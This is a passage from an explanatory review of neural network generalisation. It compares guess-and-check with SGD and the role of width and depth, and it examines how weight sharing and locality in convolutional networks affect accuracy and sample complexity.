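Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks found by guess-and-check generalise better, which would mean that widening an architecture strengthens its bias towards functions that generalise. Peleg and Hein disagree, and the dispute is over how to compare losses between networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's output by the product of its layers' weight norms, where a norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This norm can grow with width even if the function does not become steeper. For example, a $k\times k$ identity matrix leaves every input unchanged but has norm $\sqrt{k}$.

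Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the image, measured over the training and test images. At a fixed value of this loss, guess-and-check became less accurate with width, the opposite of the earlier result. They therefore based their conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no such correction. They widened LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST, and repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and with a fully connected network and a small ResNet. SGD's test accuracy improved with width throughout. Guess-and-check's accuracy stayed about the same, apart from a slight gain among the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10, and so did the chance that a random draw fits. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore came from SGD.

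When Peleg and Hein added layers, guess-and-check became less accurate, and SGD became less accurate or stayed level. They attribute the harm to the architecture because both methods suffered. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks are known to do well with enough data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about width and depth in a simpler problem, recovering a matrix from a few measurements of it. The network is a product of $d$ weight matrices of width $k$, in some cases with an activation function between them. For activation functions with $\sigma(-a)=-\sigma(a)$ and normally distributed weights, fitting the measurements changes the probability of good generalisation by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$. A very wide network found by guessing is therefore hardly more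 likely to generalise well than one drawn without looking at the data. When there is no activation function, the weights are normalised and the target matrix has rank one (all its rows are multiples of one another), the probability that a network fitting the measurements generalises badly is at most a constant times $1/d$, so guess-and-check almost always works for very deep networks.

For example, suppose a 2×2 matrix has 2 and 4 in its first row and 3 below the 2, and the fourth entry is unknown. If the matrix has rank one, the fourth entry must be $4\times3/2=6$. Multiplying many random matrices gives a result close to rank one, so most deep networks that fit the three known entries also get the fourth roughly right. In a very wide, shallow network, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so the fourth can't be predicted from the other three.

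In experiments with 5×5 matrices and 15 measurements, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth with a linear or tanh activation. A theorem for two-layer linear networks supports the result for width, so Alexander and colleagues could claim the first proof that gradient descent sometimes generalises where guess-and-check cannot. But they chose test measurements that are unrelated to the training ones. By contrast, two images of a 7 overlap, so even a very wide random network tends to respond to them similarly. This may be why guess-and-check did not fall to chance accuracy in Peleg and Hein's wide networks. Depth helps in the matrix problem because the target has the kind of structure that products of many matrices favour.

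### The components that make random networks simple

The preference for simple functions is not common to all neural networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many architectures, computed each network's output on a regular grid of inputs, and decomposed the result into waves. One of their measures of complexity is the average frequency,

$$C(f)=\frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)},$$

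where $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. Two other measures, based on polynomials and on compression, gave similar rankings.

Fully connected networks with ReLU activations almost always produced simple functions, at any depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and with weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Width made no difference, which agrees with Peleg and Hein's results for guess-and-check.

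Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency, so the functions it computes with random weights look like white noise. When they repeated Chiang and colleagues' experiment with this network, the solutions found by random search no longer generalised. Random search therefore finds solutions that generalise only when the architecture makes suitable functions common.

Which functions are suitable depends on the task. In one test, networks had to add several whole numbers and decide whether the sum's remainder after division by $M$ was at most $M/2$. Smaller values of $M$ make the answer alternate more rapidly as the sum grows. ReLU networks trained by gradient descent generalised for $M=10$, but for $M=7$ and $M=4$ they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new cases. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the experimenters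 tuned the scale of the values entering the activation function. Others failed at every scale, so matching the complexity of the task helps but does not guarantee success.

A follow-up study of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, points to the same conclusion. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) learned the shapes of a transformer's nonlinear functions from one dataset, froze them, and retrained all the weights from scratch. The new networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as the standard design. Most of these gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the specialised designs did worse than the standard one. On natural language, the gains were small but carried over between datasets.

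### Larger training sets

Guess-and-check quickly becomes impossible as the training set grows. If a draw matches each of $n$ two-class labels half the time, independently, the search needs about $2^n$ draws, or about four billion for 32 examples. With ten equally likely classes, it needs about $10^n$. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements. The networks they found generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. However, as acknowledged in the talk, these searches do not test the volume hypothesis directly, because they do not draw the weights independently.

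Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got further by estimating the volumes instead of waiting for a lucky draw. They limited every weight to −1 or 1 and let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, flips a few weights at a time and accepts the change with probability

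$$\min\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

where $A'$ and $Q'$ are the accuracies after the change. Each visit to a pair of accuracies raises the current estimate of $g$ for that pair, which makes further visits less likely. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates give the relative volumes, even if these differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The test accuracy with the largest volume at perfect training accuracy is then the one that guess-and-check would almost certainly reach.

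Pakman and colleagues applied this to three small CNNs with 30, 300 and 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This could reconcile the results of Peleg and Hein, whose main experiments used at most 32 images, with those of Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's group often found the largest volume at test accuracies that matched or beat SGD's, though in one example this no longer held in wide networks.

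A shrinking gap is weaker support for the architecture than it may seem, because more examples rule out more of the bad functions. Any two methods that fit the examples will therefore tend to agree more. But examples can only rule out functions this way if the architecture links the answers on different inputs. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, describe a related effect in which some solutions that generalise well take up little volume and are unlikely to be found with few examples, but adding examples makes their volume large relative to that of other solutions.

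Random search is infeasible for large networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The chance of drawing some equally good model is higher, because the estimate covers only a neighbourhood of one solution. They also found that networks that had overfitted occupied smaller volumes than networks that generalised, as the volume hypothesis predicts. However, they think real training probably doesn't sample weights exactly in proportion to volume.

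The preference for simplicity also depends on the distribution of the weights. Pakman and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mingard and colleagues in which the probability that a random network computed a given function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. Moving the networks towards a "chaotic" regime weakened this preference and harmed generalisation.

### Guessing is still learning

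Guess-and-check never adjusts the weights it draws, but it uses the training labels to select which draws to keep. In the tiny network, 5.6% of all draws compute OR, compared with 88% of the draws that fit three training examples. Fitting 16 two-class labels means keeping roughly one draw in 65,536, which puts about 16 bits of information about the labels into the weights. This is far less than the millions of bits in the subnetworks that Ramanujan and colleagues selected, but without it the network would classify at chance. These experiments therefore separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser, but they don't show how much of the generalisation comes from the architecture and how much from learning.

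They also provide little evidence about convolution. Only 54 of the 75,958 weights in Pakman and colleagues' basic network are in the convolutional layer, as are about 2,500 of the 43,746 in Peleg and Hein's full-width LeNet for MNIST. Peleg and Hein's fully connected network received images at half the resolution and had a different number of weights, so comparing it with LeNet would not isolate the effect of weight sharing or locality.

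## Removing weight sharing and locality from image classifiers

An experimenter can separate the effects of weight sharing and locality in a classifier by training a CNN, the same network with separate filters at every position (a locally connected network, or LCN), and a network in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. Yann LeCun made a small comparison of this kind in 1989, and others have since repeated it with far larger networks. Both properties usually help, but which helps more varies between experiments.

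### Five digit networks from 1989

LeCun's report, *Generalization and Network Design Strategies*, used 120 digits drawn with a computer mouse, 12 of each. He placed every drawing at four neighbouring horizontal positions in a 16×16 frame, which gave 480 images. He trained five networks on 320 of these, chosen at random, and tested them on the other 160. All five classified every training image correctly.

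| Network | Hidden layers | Connections | Free parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | none | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | one, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | two, locally connected | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | two, local, the first with shared weights | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | two, local, both with shared weights | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

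Accuracy rose by 1.5 points (about 2 of the 160 test images) from Net-2 to Net-3, which has local connections, and by another 9.9 points (about 16 images) from Net-3 to Net-5, which shares weights in both layers. LeCun concluded that a network generalises better when it has fewer free parameters. But Net-5 has only 166 fewer parameters than Net-3, a small change for such a large gain. Net-5 also has more channels, with two instead of one in the first hidden layer and four instead of one in the second, so the 9.9-point gain combines the effects of sharing and width. Similarly, Net-3 has one more hidden layer than Net-2, so the 1.5-point gain does not measure the effect of locality alone.

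The test was also unusually favourable to shared weights. With a random split of the shifted copies, about 97% of the test images would show a drawing that also appeared in the training set at another position. The networks mostly had to recognise drawings they had trained on after a shift of one to three pixels, and a shared filter responds to a feature in the same way wherever it appears.

### The same comparison on photographs

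Most modern CNNs are hard to test in this way because their fully connected versions would be too large to train. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, designed two CNNs to avoid the problem. The deep one has eight convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, and the shallow one has a single convolutional layer with 9×9 filters. Both end in two fully connected layers, and neither has pooling or residual connections.

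For each CNN, Neyshabur trained an LCN with the same connections and a fully connected network with the same layers and units. He chose the number of channels so that the fully connected versions had about 256 million parameters, and tuned the training settings separately for each network. The table gives the percentage test accuracy after 400 and 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). CIFAR-100 has as many training photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

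| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 | 88.84 / 89.79 | 63.73 / 62.26 | 95.65 / 95.86 |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 | 86.13 / 86.07 | 58.58 / 55.71 | 95.71 / 95.85 |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 | 64.78 / 63.62 | 36.61 / 35.51 | 92.52 / 90.97 |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 | 84.14 / 87.05 | 59.48 / 62.51 | 92.34 / 93.38 |
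| Shallow, locally connected | 147 | 81.52 / 85.86 | 56.64 / 62.03 | 92.51 / 93.98 |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 | 72.77 / 78.63 | 47.72 / 51.43 | 88.64 / 91.80 |

Removing weight sharing from the deep network after 400 epochs lowers its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.71 points, and then removing locality lowers it by another 21.35. The table below gives both drops for each dataset.

| Network | Loss from removing | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
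|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, 400 epochs | sharing | 2.71 | 5.15 | −0.06 |
| Deep, 400 epochs | then locality | 21.35 | 21.97 | 3.19 |
| Shallow, 4,000 epochs | sharing | 1.19 | 0.48 | −0.60 |
| Shallow, 4,000 epochs | then locality | 7.23 | 10.60 | 2.18 |

Removing locality reduces performance more than removing weight sharing in every case, and on SVHN the LCN does as well as the CNN or slightly better. Neyshabur concluded that the main benefit of convolution comes from local connectivity, whereas LeCun's figures suggest the opposite.

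### Why the split is not fixed

The accuracy lost by removing each property depends on which is removed first. Neyshabur trained networks with three of the four combinations of locality and sharing. The missing network would have sharing but no locality, applying the same image-sized filters at every position. Suppose its deep version scored $a$ per cent on CIFAR-10. Removing locality first would then lower accuracy by $88.84-a$ points, and removing sharing afterwards would lower it by another $a-64.78$. Sharing would appear more important than locality if $a$ were above 76.81.

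The deep fully connected network is also a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10, the shallow fully connected network beats it by 8 points after 400 epochs and by 15 after 4,000, with about the same number of parameters. The deep LCN beats the shallow network by 13.4 points after 400 epochs and by 7.4 after 4,000. Much of the 21-point loss therefore comes from the particular fully connected network that Neyshabur's conversion produces.

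Weight sharing did little to reduce the total number of parameters in these networks. By Neyshabur's formulas, about 64% of the deep CNN's parameters are in its fully connected layers, which the LCN also has. In the shallow CNN, the convolutional layer has only about 36,000 of the 138 million parameters. Untying the filters multiplied the total number of parameters by 2.4 in the deep network and by 1.07 in the shallow one, whereas it multiplied the parameters of the single layer in the earlier 32×32 example by 1,024.

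The lack of pooling probably also reduces the measured benefit of weight sharing. Averaging a channel over all positions is useful if its responses mean the same thing everywhere, as they do when one filter produces them all. In an LCN, the filters at different positions would first have to learn to detect the same thing. Without pooling, Neyshabur's LCNs didn't have to learn this, and his CNNs didn't get the shift invariance that averaging provides.

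In *Learning in the Machine*, Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019) showed that weight sharing provides little translation invariance without pooling. They compared a CNN with three convolutional layers and no pooling to the equivalent LCN. After training on centred MNIST digits, the CNN classified 99.1% of new centred digits correctly and the LCN 98.8%. When they shifted the test digits by up to a quarter of the image's width and height, accuracy fell to 36.7% for the CNN and 37.2% for the LCN. The CNN's filters responded to a shifted digit in the same way, but its fully connected layers had learned to classify digits from responses in the centre.

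### Objects that can appear anywhere

Shifting the training images changes the result. Ott and colleagues moved each CIFAR-10 training image by a random amount, up to a maximum that they varied, and tested the networks on images that they had not moved:

| Largest shift in training | CNN | LCN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.1% | 64.7% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 77.3% | 73.2% | 4.2 |
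| 30% | 77.4% | 72.0% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 75.2% | 68.2% | 6.9 |

When objects can be anywhere in the image, an LCN has to learn each feature separately at every position, using only the images in which the feature appears there. A CNN learns each feature once, from all the images that contain it. This fits the growing difference in the table. It also suggests that sharing helps more on photographs in general than on datasets with centred objects.

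When Ott and colleagues trained CNNs and LCNs with the same shifts, the CNN was more accurate at every level they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. An LCN trained with shifts did beat a CNN trained without them (73.2% against 67.1%). Their own conclusion was more favourable to LCNs. They wrote that LCNs match CNNs when the training images contain suitable shifts.

Separate filters let a network learn where features belong. When Ott and colleagues swapped the upper-right and lower-left quarters of the MNIST test digits, the CNN still classified nearly half of them correctly, and the LCN did nearly 20% worse. The features were the same but in the wrong places, and the LCN depended more on their arrangement. This can help with aligned images such as portraits, and several face-recognition networks of the mid-2010s had locally connected layers.

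Theory also provides a case in which an LCN does as well as a CNN. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) analyses a problem in which the correct answer depends on a short run of neighbouring bits. Local connections are enough to learn it efficiently, without weight sharing.

### Residual networks and ImageNet

Weight sharing matters much more in larger networks on harder tasks. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with and without it because neurons in the brain cannot copy one another's connection strengths, which makes CNNs questionable as models of vision. The paper used a 20-layer ResNet for the small datasets and an 18-layer ResNet with half the usual number of channels for ImageNet. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 100,000 training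 images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.3% | 59.2% | 38.6% | 63.5% |
| LCN | 80.9% | 49.8% | 29.6% | 46.7% |
| LCN, 16 shifted copies of each image | 85.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | – |
| LCN, filters averaged every 100 batches | 82.0% | 52.8% | 37.1% | 54.5% |
| LCN, filters averaged every 10 batches | 85.1% | 55.7% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
| LCN, filters averaged every batch | 87.4% | 58.7% | 41.6% | 61.7% |

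Removing weight sharing lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 7.4 points, nearly three times the drop in Neyshabur's deep network. One reason for the larger drop may be that ResNets normally average over all positions before the readout. The two studies also differ in optimiser, depth and how they altered training images, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of this averaging.

On ImageNet, removing weight sharing lowers accuracy by 16.8 points, based on a single training run of each network. This is more than twice the drop on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images. Sharing can therefore help even with far more data than LeCun's 320 training images. The task and the network also differ between the two datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

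In the rows with averaging, Pogodin and colleagues let the filters at different positions learn separately for a number of batches, then replaced them with averages and continued training. They averaged each filter only with those a multiple of three positions away horizontally and vertically, so each channel kept nine different versions of every 3×3 filter. With averaging every ten batches, the ImageNet network recovered 12.6 of the 16.8 points, so sharing can provide most of its benefit without being exact, continuous or complete.

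Suppose $N$ filters in a group start equal to $w$, and each takes one step of ordinary gradient descent, using its own gradient $g_i$. Their average is then

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w-\eta g_i)=w-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i.$$

A single shared filter would take the same step with step size $\eta/N$, because its gradient is the sum of the gradients from all its positions. The match is only approximate in these experiments because the optimiser rescales each weight's step. Averaging applies what the network learns at each position to all the others, without adding images or removing connections, so in these networks sharing works by making learning more effective.

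To make the procedure plausible for a brain, Pogodin and colleagues proposed a sleep-like phase in which connections within a layer give all neurons in a group the same input $x$. Each neuron's weights then change according to

$$\Delta w_i\propto-(z_i-\bar z)\,x-\gamma\,(w_i-w_i^{\text{start}}),$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's response, $\bar z$ is the group's average and $w_i^{\text{start}}$ holds its weights at the start of the phase. A neuron that responds more than average weakens the connections that caused this, and with varied inputs and a small $\gamma$ the weights approach their average. Simulations of single layers confirmed this, but in the image classifiers the researchers set the averages directly to save time.

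Brain-Score is a benchmark that combines measures of how well a network matches visual cortex recordings and behaviour. Among the networks trained on ImageNet, the CNN scored 0.357, the plain LCN 0.349 and the LCN with averaging after every batch 0.396. On V1 alone, the plain LCN scored highest, with 0.542 against the CNN's 0.493, although it was the worst classifier.

An experiment with artificial data suggests why weight sharing may matter more for complex tasks. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) trained networks on sequences generated by layered rules, in which hidden variables at one level produce those at the next. The networks' loss fell in steps as they learned this structure. An LCN reached the first two steps about as quickly as a CNN, but needed noticeably more training for the third and more still for the fourth. Its later progress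 resembled that of a transformer, apart from a constant factor in training time. Locality was enough for the simplest structure, but weight sharing sped up learning of the higher levels.

Neyshabur's results partly fit this pattern. After 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, the deep CNN was 2.7 points more accurate than the shallow one, while the deep LCN was only 0.2 points more accurate than the shallow LCN. On CIFAR-100, however, depth did not help the CNN after 4,000 epochs either.

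### Sharing some of the weights

A network can also share its weights less than a CNN does but more than an LCN. Elsayed, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity*, gave each layer $K$ sets of filters and let every position mix them in its own proportions:

$$F^{(i,j)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w^{(k)}_{i,j}\,F^{(k)}.$$

With $K=1$ every position has the same filters, as in a convolution, and raising $K$ relaxes the sharing. The proportions depend only on a number for the row and another for the column, so they add few parameters. In small three-layer networks, an intermediate degree of sharing gave better accuracy than either a convolution or an LCN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the portrait dataset CelebA.

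Elsayed and colleagues give the example of landscapes with sky above and ground below. Different patches of sky can use the same filters, but sky and ground may need different ones. A locally connected network (LCN) can represent this arrangement, or even an exact convolution, so it could learn either. In practice it overfits, because the filters at each position are trained only on the patches at that position. Full sharing prevents this but cannot adapt to the regular layout of many photographs.

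### Tying weights in other patterns

Weight sharing reduces the number of parameters, but that alone does not explain its benefit. Chang and Lipson (2023), in *Balanced and Deterministic Weight-sharing Helps Network Performance*, tied the weights of fully connected networks in patterns unrelated to convolution. They numbered all the connections and assigned each one to an entry in a table of $n$ values. Connections assigned to the same entry share a weight, and training adjusts the entries.

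In one set of experiments, they varied how evenly the connections were spread over the table. Uneven patterns, in which a few entries served many connections, gave lower accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In another, they added randomness to a regular pattern:

$$w_i=\text{table}\big[(i+u_i)\bmod n\big],$$

where $u_i$ is a random whole number between $-r$ and $r$. With $r=0$ the pattern repeats exactly every $n$ connections, and once $r$ reaches half the table's size it is completely random. The expected load on each entry stays the same. Accuracy tended to fall as $r$ increased, although the results were noisy.

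A convolution spreads its connections evenly over its weights and follows a fixed rule, so it has both properties that helped here. Chang and Lipson suggest that randomness is harmful because it ties weights in distant parts of the network. But they did not run the direct test, which would compare convolution with a random pattern that had the same local connections and number of weights.

A theorem by Neyshabur gives one reason why the pattern of weight sharing matters. Like the bound behind Wilson's argument, it limits, with high probability, how far the true error can exceed the training error. For $m$ training examples the limit is roughly $\sqrt{(kb+|d(g)|)/2m}$, where $k$ is the number of different weights, $b$ is the number of bits per weight, and $|d(g)|$ is the number of bits needed to describe which connections share which weights. The convolutional layer in the earlier 32×32 example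 has 1,728 filter weights and about 1.77 million connections. At 16 bits each, the weights take 27,648 bits, and a short rule describes how the connections share them. With 50,000 examples the square root is about 0.53. If the same connections shared the same number of weights in an arbitrary pattern, listing that pattern would take about 19 million bits and raise the square root to about 14, which is too large to guarantee anything.

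## How many training examples weight sharing saves

A bound like Neyshabur's limits a network's error, but it doesn't show that networks without weight sharing need more training examples. The bound might be weak for such networks only because the proof is crude. The number of examples that a learner needs to reach a given error is its sample complexity. A convincing comparison of sample complexity needs a proof that a CNN reaches a given error with a certain number of examples, and another that an LCN or a fully connected network (FCN) cannot reach that error with the same number. Photographs are too irregular for such proofs, but since 2020 researchers have found them for several artificial problems.

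### A pattern that can appear in any patch

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, designed a problem that resembles spotting a cat somewhere in a noisy photograph. Each input consists of $k$ patches of $d$ numbers. An unknown pattern $w^*$, a list of $d$ numbers with length 1, appears in one random patch with a plus or minus sign, and this sign $y$ is the label. Every number in the input also contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the pattern is in patch $i$, then

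$$x^{(i)}=y\,w^*+\sigma\,\varepsilon^{(i)},\qquad x^{(j)}=\sigma\,\varepsilon^{(j)}\ \text{ for } j\neq i.$$

The three networks compared each have $k$ hidden units. In the CNN, every unit applies the same filter $w$ to its own patch, so the output is $\sum_i\phi_b(w\cdot x^{(i)})$. In the LCN, each unit applies its own filter $w_i$ to its patch, and in the FCN, each unit reads the whole input. The activation function $\phi_b$ sets responses between $-b$ and $b$ to zero and moves stronger ones closer to zero by $b$, so it can suppress the weak responses from patches that contain only noise.

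| Network | Weights | Examples needed | With $k=16$, $d=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | $d$ | at most $\sigma^2(k+d)$ | 80 |
| LCN | $kd$ | from $\sigma^2kd$ to $\sigma^2k(k+d)$ | 1,024 to 1,280 |
| FCN | $k^2d$ | at least $\sigma^2k^2d$ | 16,384 |

These bounds leave out constant factors and logarithms, and the last column also leaves out $\sigma^2$, so the figures are useful only for comparing the networks. In this example, removing weight sharing multiplies the number of examples needed by at least 12.8, and then removing locality multiplies it by at least 12.8 again. The formal result for FCNs assumes that $\sigma$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{k}$. At that noise level every figure in the last column shrinks by a factor of 16, which leaves the ratios unchanged. The FCN also needs at least $40k$ examples, however little noise there is.

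The factor $d$ arises because the network must learn a pattern of $d$ numbers. The LCN's factor of $k$ arises because it has a separate filter for each patch. The pattern appears in any particular patch in only one of every $k$ examples, and the other examples provide no information about what that patch's filter should be. Each filter needs about $\sigma^2d$ useful examples but gets only about $m/k$ from $m$ examples, so $m$ must be about $\sigma^2kd$. In the CNN, every example is useful for learning the single filter.

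The FCN also has to learn $k$ separate patterns, one for each place where $w^*$ can appear. It has a second factor of $k$ because each of its units reads all $kd$ numbers, and nothing in the architecture indicates which $d$ of them form a patch. Each pattern therefore takes about $\sigma^2kd$ useful examples to learn, instead of $\sigma^2d$.

The CNN's bound contains $k+d$, although its filter has only $d$ numbers. The extra $k$ comes from the way Lahoti and colleagues analysed training, which takes just two gradient steps. A rough calculation shows what happens in the first. The step adds up contributions from all the patches, so it moves the filter towards $w^*$ but also adds noise from $k$ patches. After averaging over $m$ examples, this noise has a squared length of about $\sigma^2kd/m$. The cosine similarity between the filter and the pattern is then about $\sqrt{m/(\sigma^2kd)}$. At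 $m=\sigma^2(k+d)$ this equals

$$\sqrt{\frac1k+\frac1d},$$

or 0.28 in the example. The filter's response to a patch of pure noise is typically $\sigma$, which is at most about 0.25 here. With slightly more examples (the omitted logarithms), the pattern's response exceeds nearly all the noise, the threshold $b$ removes most of the empty patches, and the second step brings the filter close to $w^*$. Lahoti and colleagues describe the extra $k$ as an artefact of this analysis, though it might also be a real cost of using gradient descent.

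### Why the bounds depend on the training method

The lower bound for FCNs can't hold for every training algorithm. An FCN can imitate a CNN exactly if the weights outside each patch are zero and the weights inside are the same for every patch. Someone could therefore train a CNN on a few examples and copy its weights into an FCN. This procedure would count as an FCN training algorithm, but it would need no more examples than the CNN. A useful lower bound must exclude such procedures and still cover ordinary training.

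In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) found a condition that does this, which Lahoti and colleagues also use. It concerns rotations of the input, which multiply the list of pixel values by an orthogonal matrix $U$. Such a rotation usually mixes all the pixels together instead of turning the picture. It preserves the length of every input and the angles between inputs. A fixed reordering of the pixels is a special case.

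Suppose an FCN has first-layer weights $W_0$ and trains on inputs $x_i$. A second copy starts with first-layer weights $W_0U^\top$ and trains on the rotated inputs $Ux_i$. Since $W_0U^\top Ux_i=W_0x_i$, both copies produce the same outputs and make the same errors. The gradient for the first layer has the form $\sum_i\delta_ix_i^\top$, where $\delta_i$ contains the error signals that reach its units. In the second copy it becomes

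$$\sum_i\delta_i(Ux_i)^\top=\Big(\sum_i\delta_ix_i^\top\Big)U^\top.$$

If the first copy has weights $W_1$ after a step, the second has $W_1U^\top$, and their weights stay related in this way for the rest of training. If the starting weights are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, $W_0U^\top$ is as likely as $W_0$. The FCN is therefore equally accurate, on average over its starting weights, on the original problem and on every rotated version of it. If it could learn a problem about images from a few examples, it could learn every rotated version from the same number.

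Locality and weight sharing limit which rotations this argument works for. In an LCN with non-overlapping patches, $U$ can rotate each patch separately but cannot mix patches, because that would create connections the network lacks. In a CNN, $U$ must also apply the same rotation to every patch. In both networks, $U$ can also reorder whole patches. With fewer equivalent versions of a problem, a learner needs fewer examples to tell them apart.

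Li and colleagues describe a simple task on which a learner with full rotation symmetry needs many training examples. Each input has $N$ numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. The learner's prediction for a new input can depend only on that input's inner products with the training inputs. If no training input has its nonzero number at the same position as the new input, all these products are zero whether the new input's number is 1 or −1, so the learner is right only half the time. With 1,000 positions and 400 training examples, at least 600 positions do not occur in training, so the expected error is at least 30%.

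A CNN with one shared weight needs only one training example to learn whether that weight should be positive or negative. An LCN with one weight per position does no better than the FCN, because the weights at new positions never receive a gradient. The saving here therefore comes entirely from weight sharing.

Their main theorem gives a larger gap. The input consists of two lists of $N$ normally distributed numbers, and the label indicates which list has the larger sum of squares. An FCN needs on the order of $N^2$ examples, while the number a suitable CNN needs does not depend on $N$. The proof for the FCN uses a set of rotations with $N(N-1)/2$ free parameters that give substantially different versions of the problem. Since each label provides at most one bit, distinguishing the versions takes on the order of $N^2$ labels. The CNN squares its responses and pools them over each list, so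 it mainly has to learn how to compare two totals.

Li and colleagues also tested 32×32 colour images, labelled by whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Small CNNs with 10 hidden channels consistently beat FCNs with thousands of hidden units, on random inputs and on CIFAR-10 photographs. However, the CNNs' pooling suits this task unusually well, and the experiment did not include an LCN.

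Their result for predicting numbers instead of classes has no hidden constants. The target is $\sum_i\alpha_ix_i^2$ with unknown coefficients $\alpha_i$. With 100 inputs and an allowed squared error of 10% of the target's mean square, an FCN needs at least 4,634 examples and a suitable CNN at most 100. The CNN squares each input separately, so it has to learn only the 100 coefficients, whereas rotating the problem introduces products of different inputs. An LCN that squared each input separately would also need no more than 100 examples, so a large gap between CNNs and FCNs does not always mean that weight sharing helps.

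The full rotation symmetry also depends on the optimiser. Adam and AdaGrad, two common variants of gradient descent, rescale each weight's step separately, so only reorderings and sign changes of the inputs remain symmetries. For these methods, Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap on a circular strip of pixels. Two pixels are white and the rest are black, and the task is to decide whether the white pixels are neighbours or have one pixel between them. With 1,000 pixels, an FCN needs at least 100 examples to bring its expected error down to 25%, while a CNN needs 9 to have a 99% chance of making no errors. The FCN needs more examples because swapping pixels that were black in every training image leaves those images unchanged but can separate a new pair of neighbours.

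### When the pattern stays in one place

Local connections alone are enough for the task in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, because the bits that determine the answer are always at the same position. The proof that gradient descent can train a CNN on this task does not rely on the filters being equal.

Unlike in Lahoti's problem, FCNs fail on this task because of the computation rather than a shortage of examples. Suppose the input has 100 bits, each written as 1 or −1, and the label is the product of seven neighbouring bits. At the start of training, an FCN treats all sets of seven bits alike, whether or not they are neighbours, and there are billions of such sets. The expected square of the gradient for any first-layer weight is therefore at most about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is the exact gradient, averaged over all possible inputs, so more examples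 would not make it larger.

An accompanying experiment used rows of MNIST digits, with the parity of the middle three digits as the label. The CNN and the LCN performed well on rows of every length tested, while the FCN did no better than chance on rows of 19 digits. The LCN was clearly better than the CNN, probably because its central filters could specialise in the digits that determined the label. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits, the FCN was much better than the other two on short rows.

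Fixing the position would also remove the CNN's advantage in Lahoti's problem. If the pattern always appeared in the same patch, every example would help train the same LCN filter, and the factor of $k$ would disappear. Similarly, if the pattern could appear in only 4 of the 16 patches, an LCN would need about $4d$ examples instead of $16d$, again ignoring noise and constants. So the saving from weight sharing depends on how many places the pattern can appear in, not just on how many positions share the filter. This agrees with the experiments of Ott and colleagues, in which the CNN's lead over the LCN generally grew as objects moved further from the centre.

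### One shared filter and P separate ones

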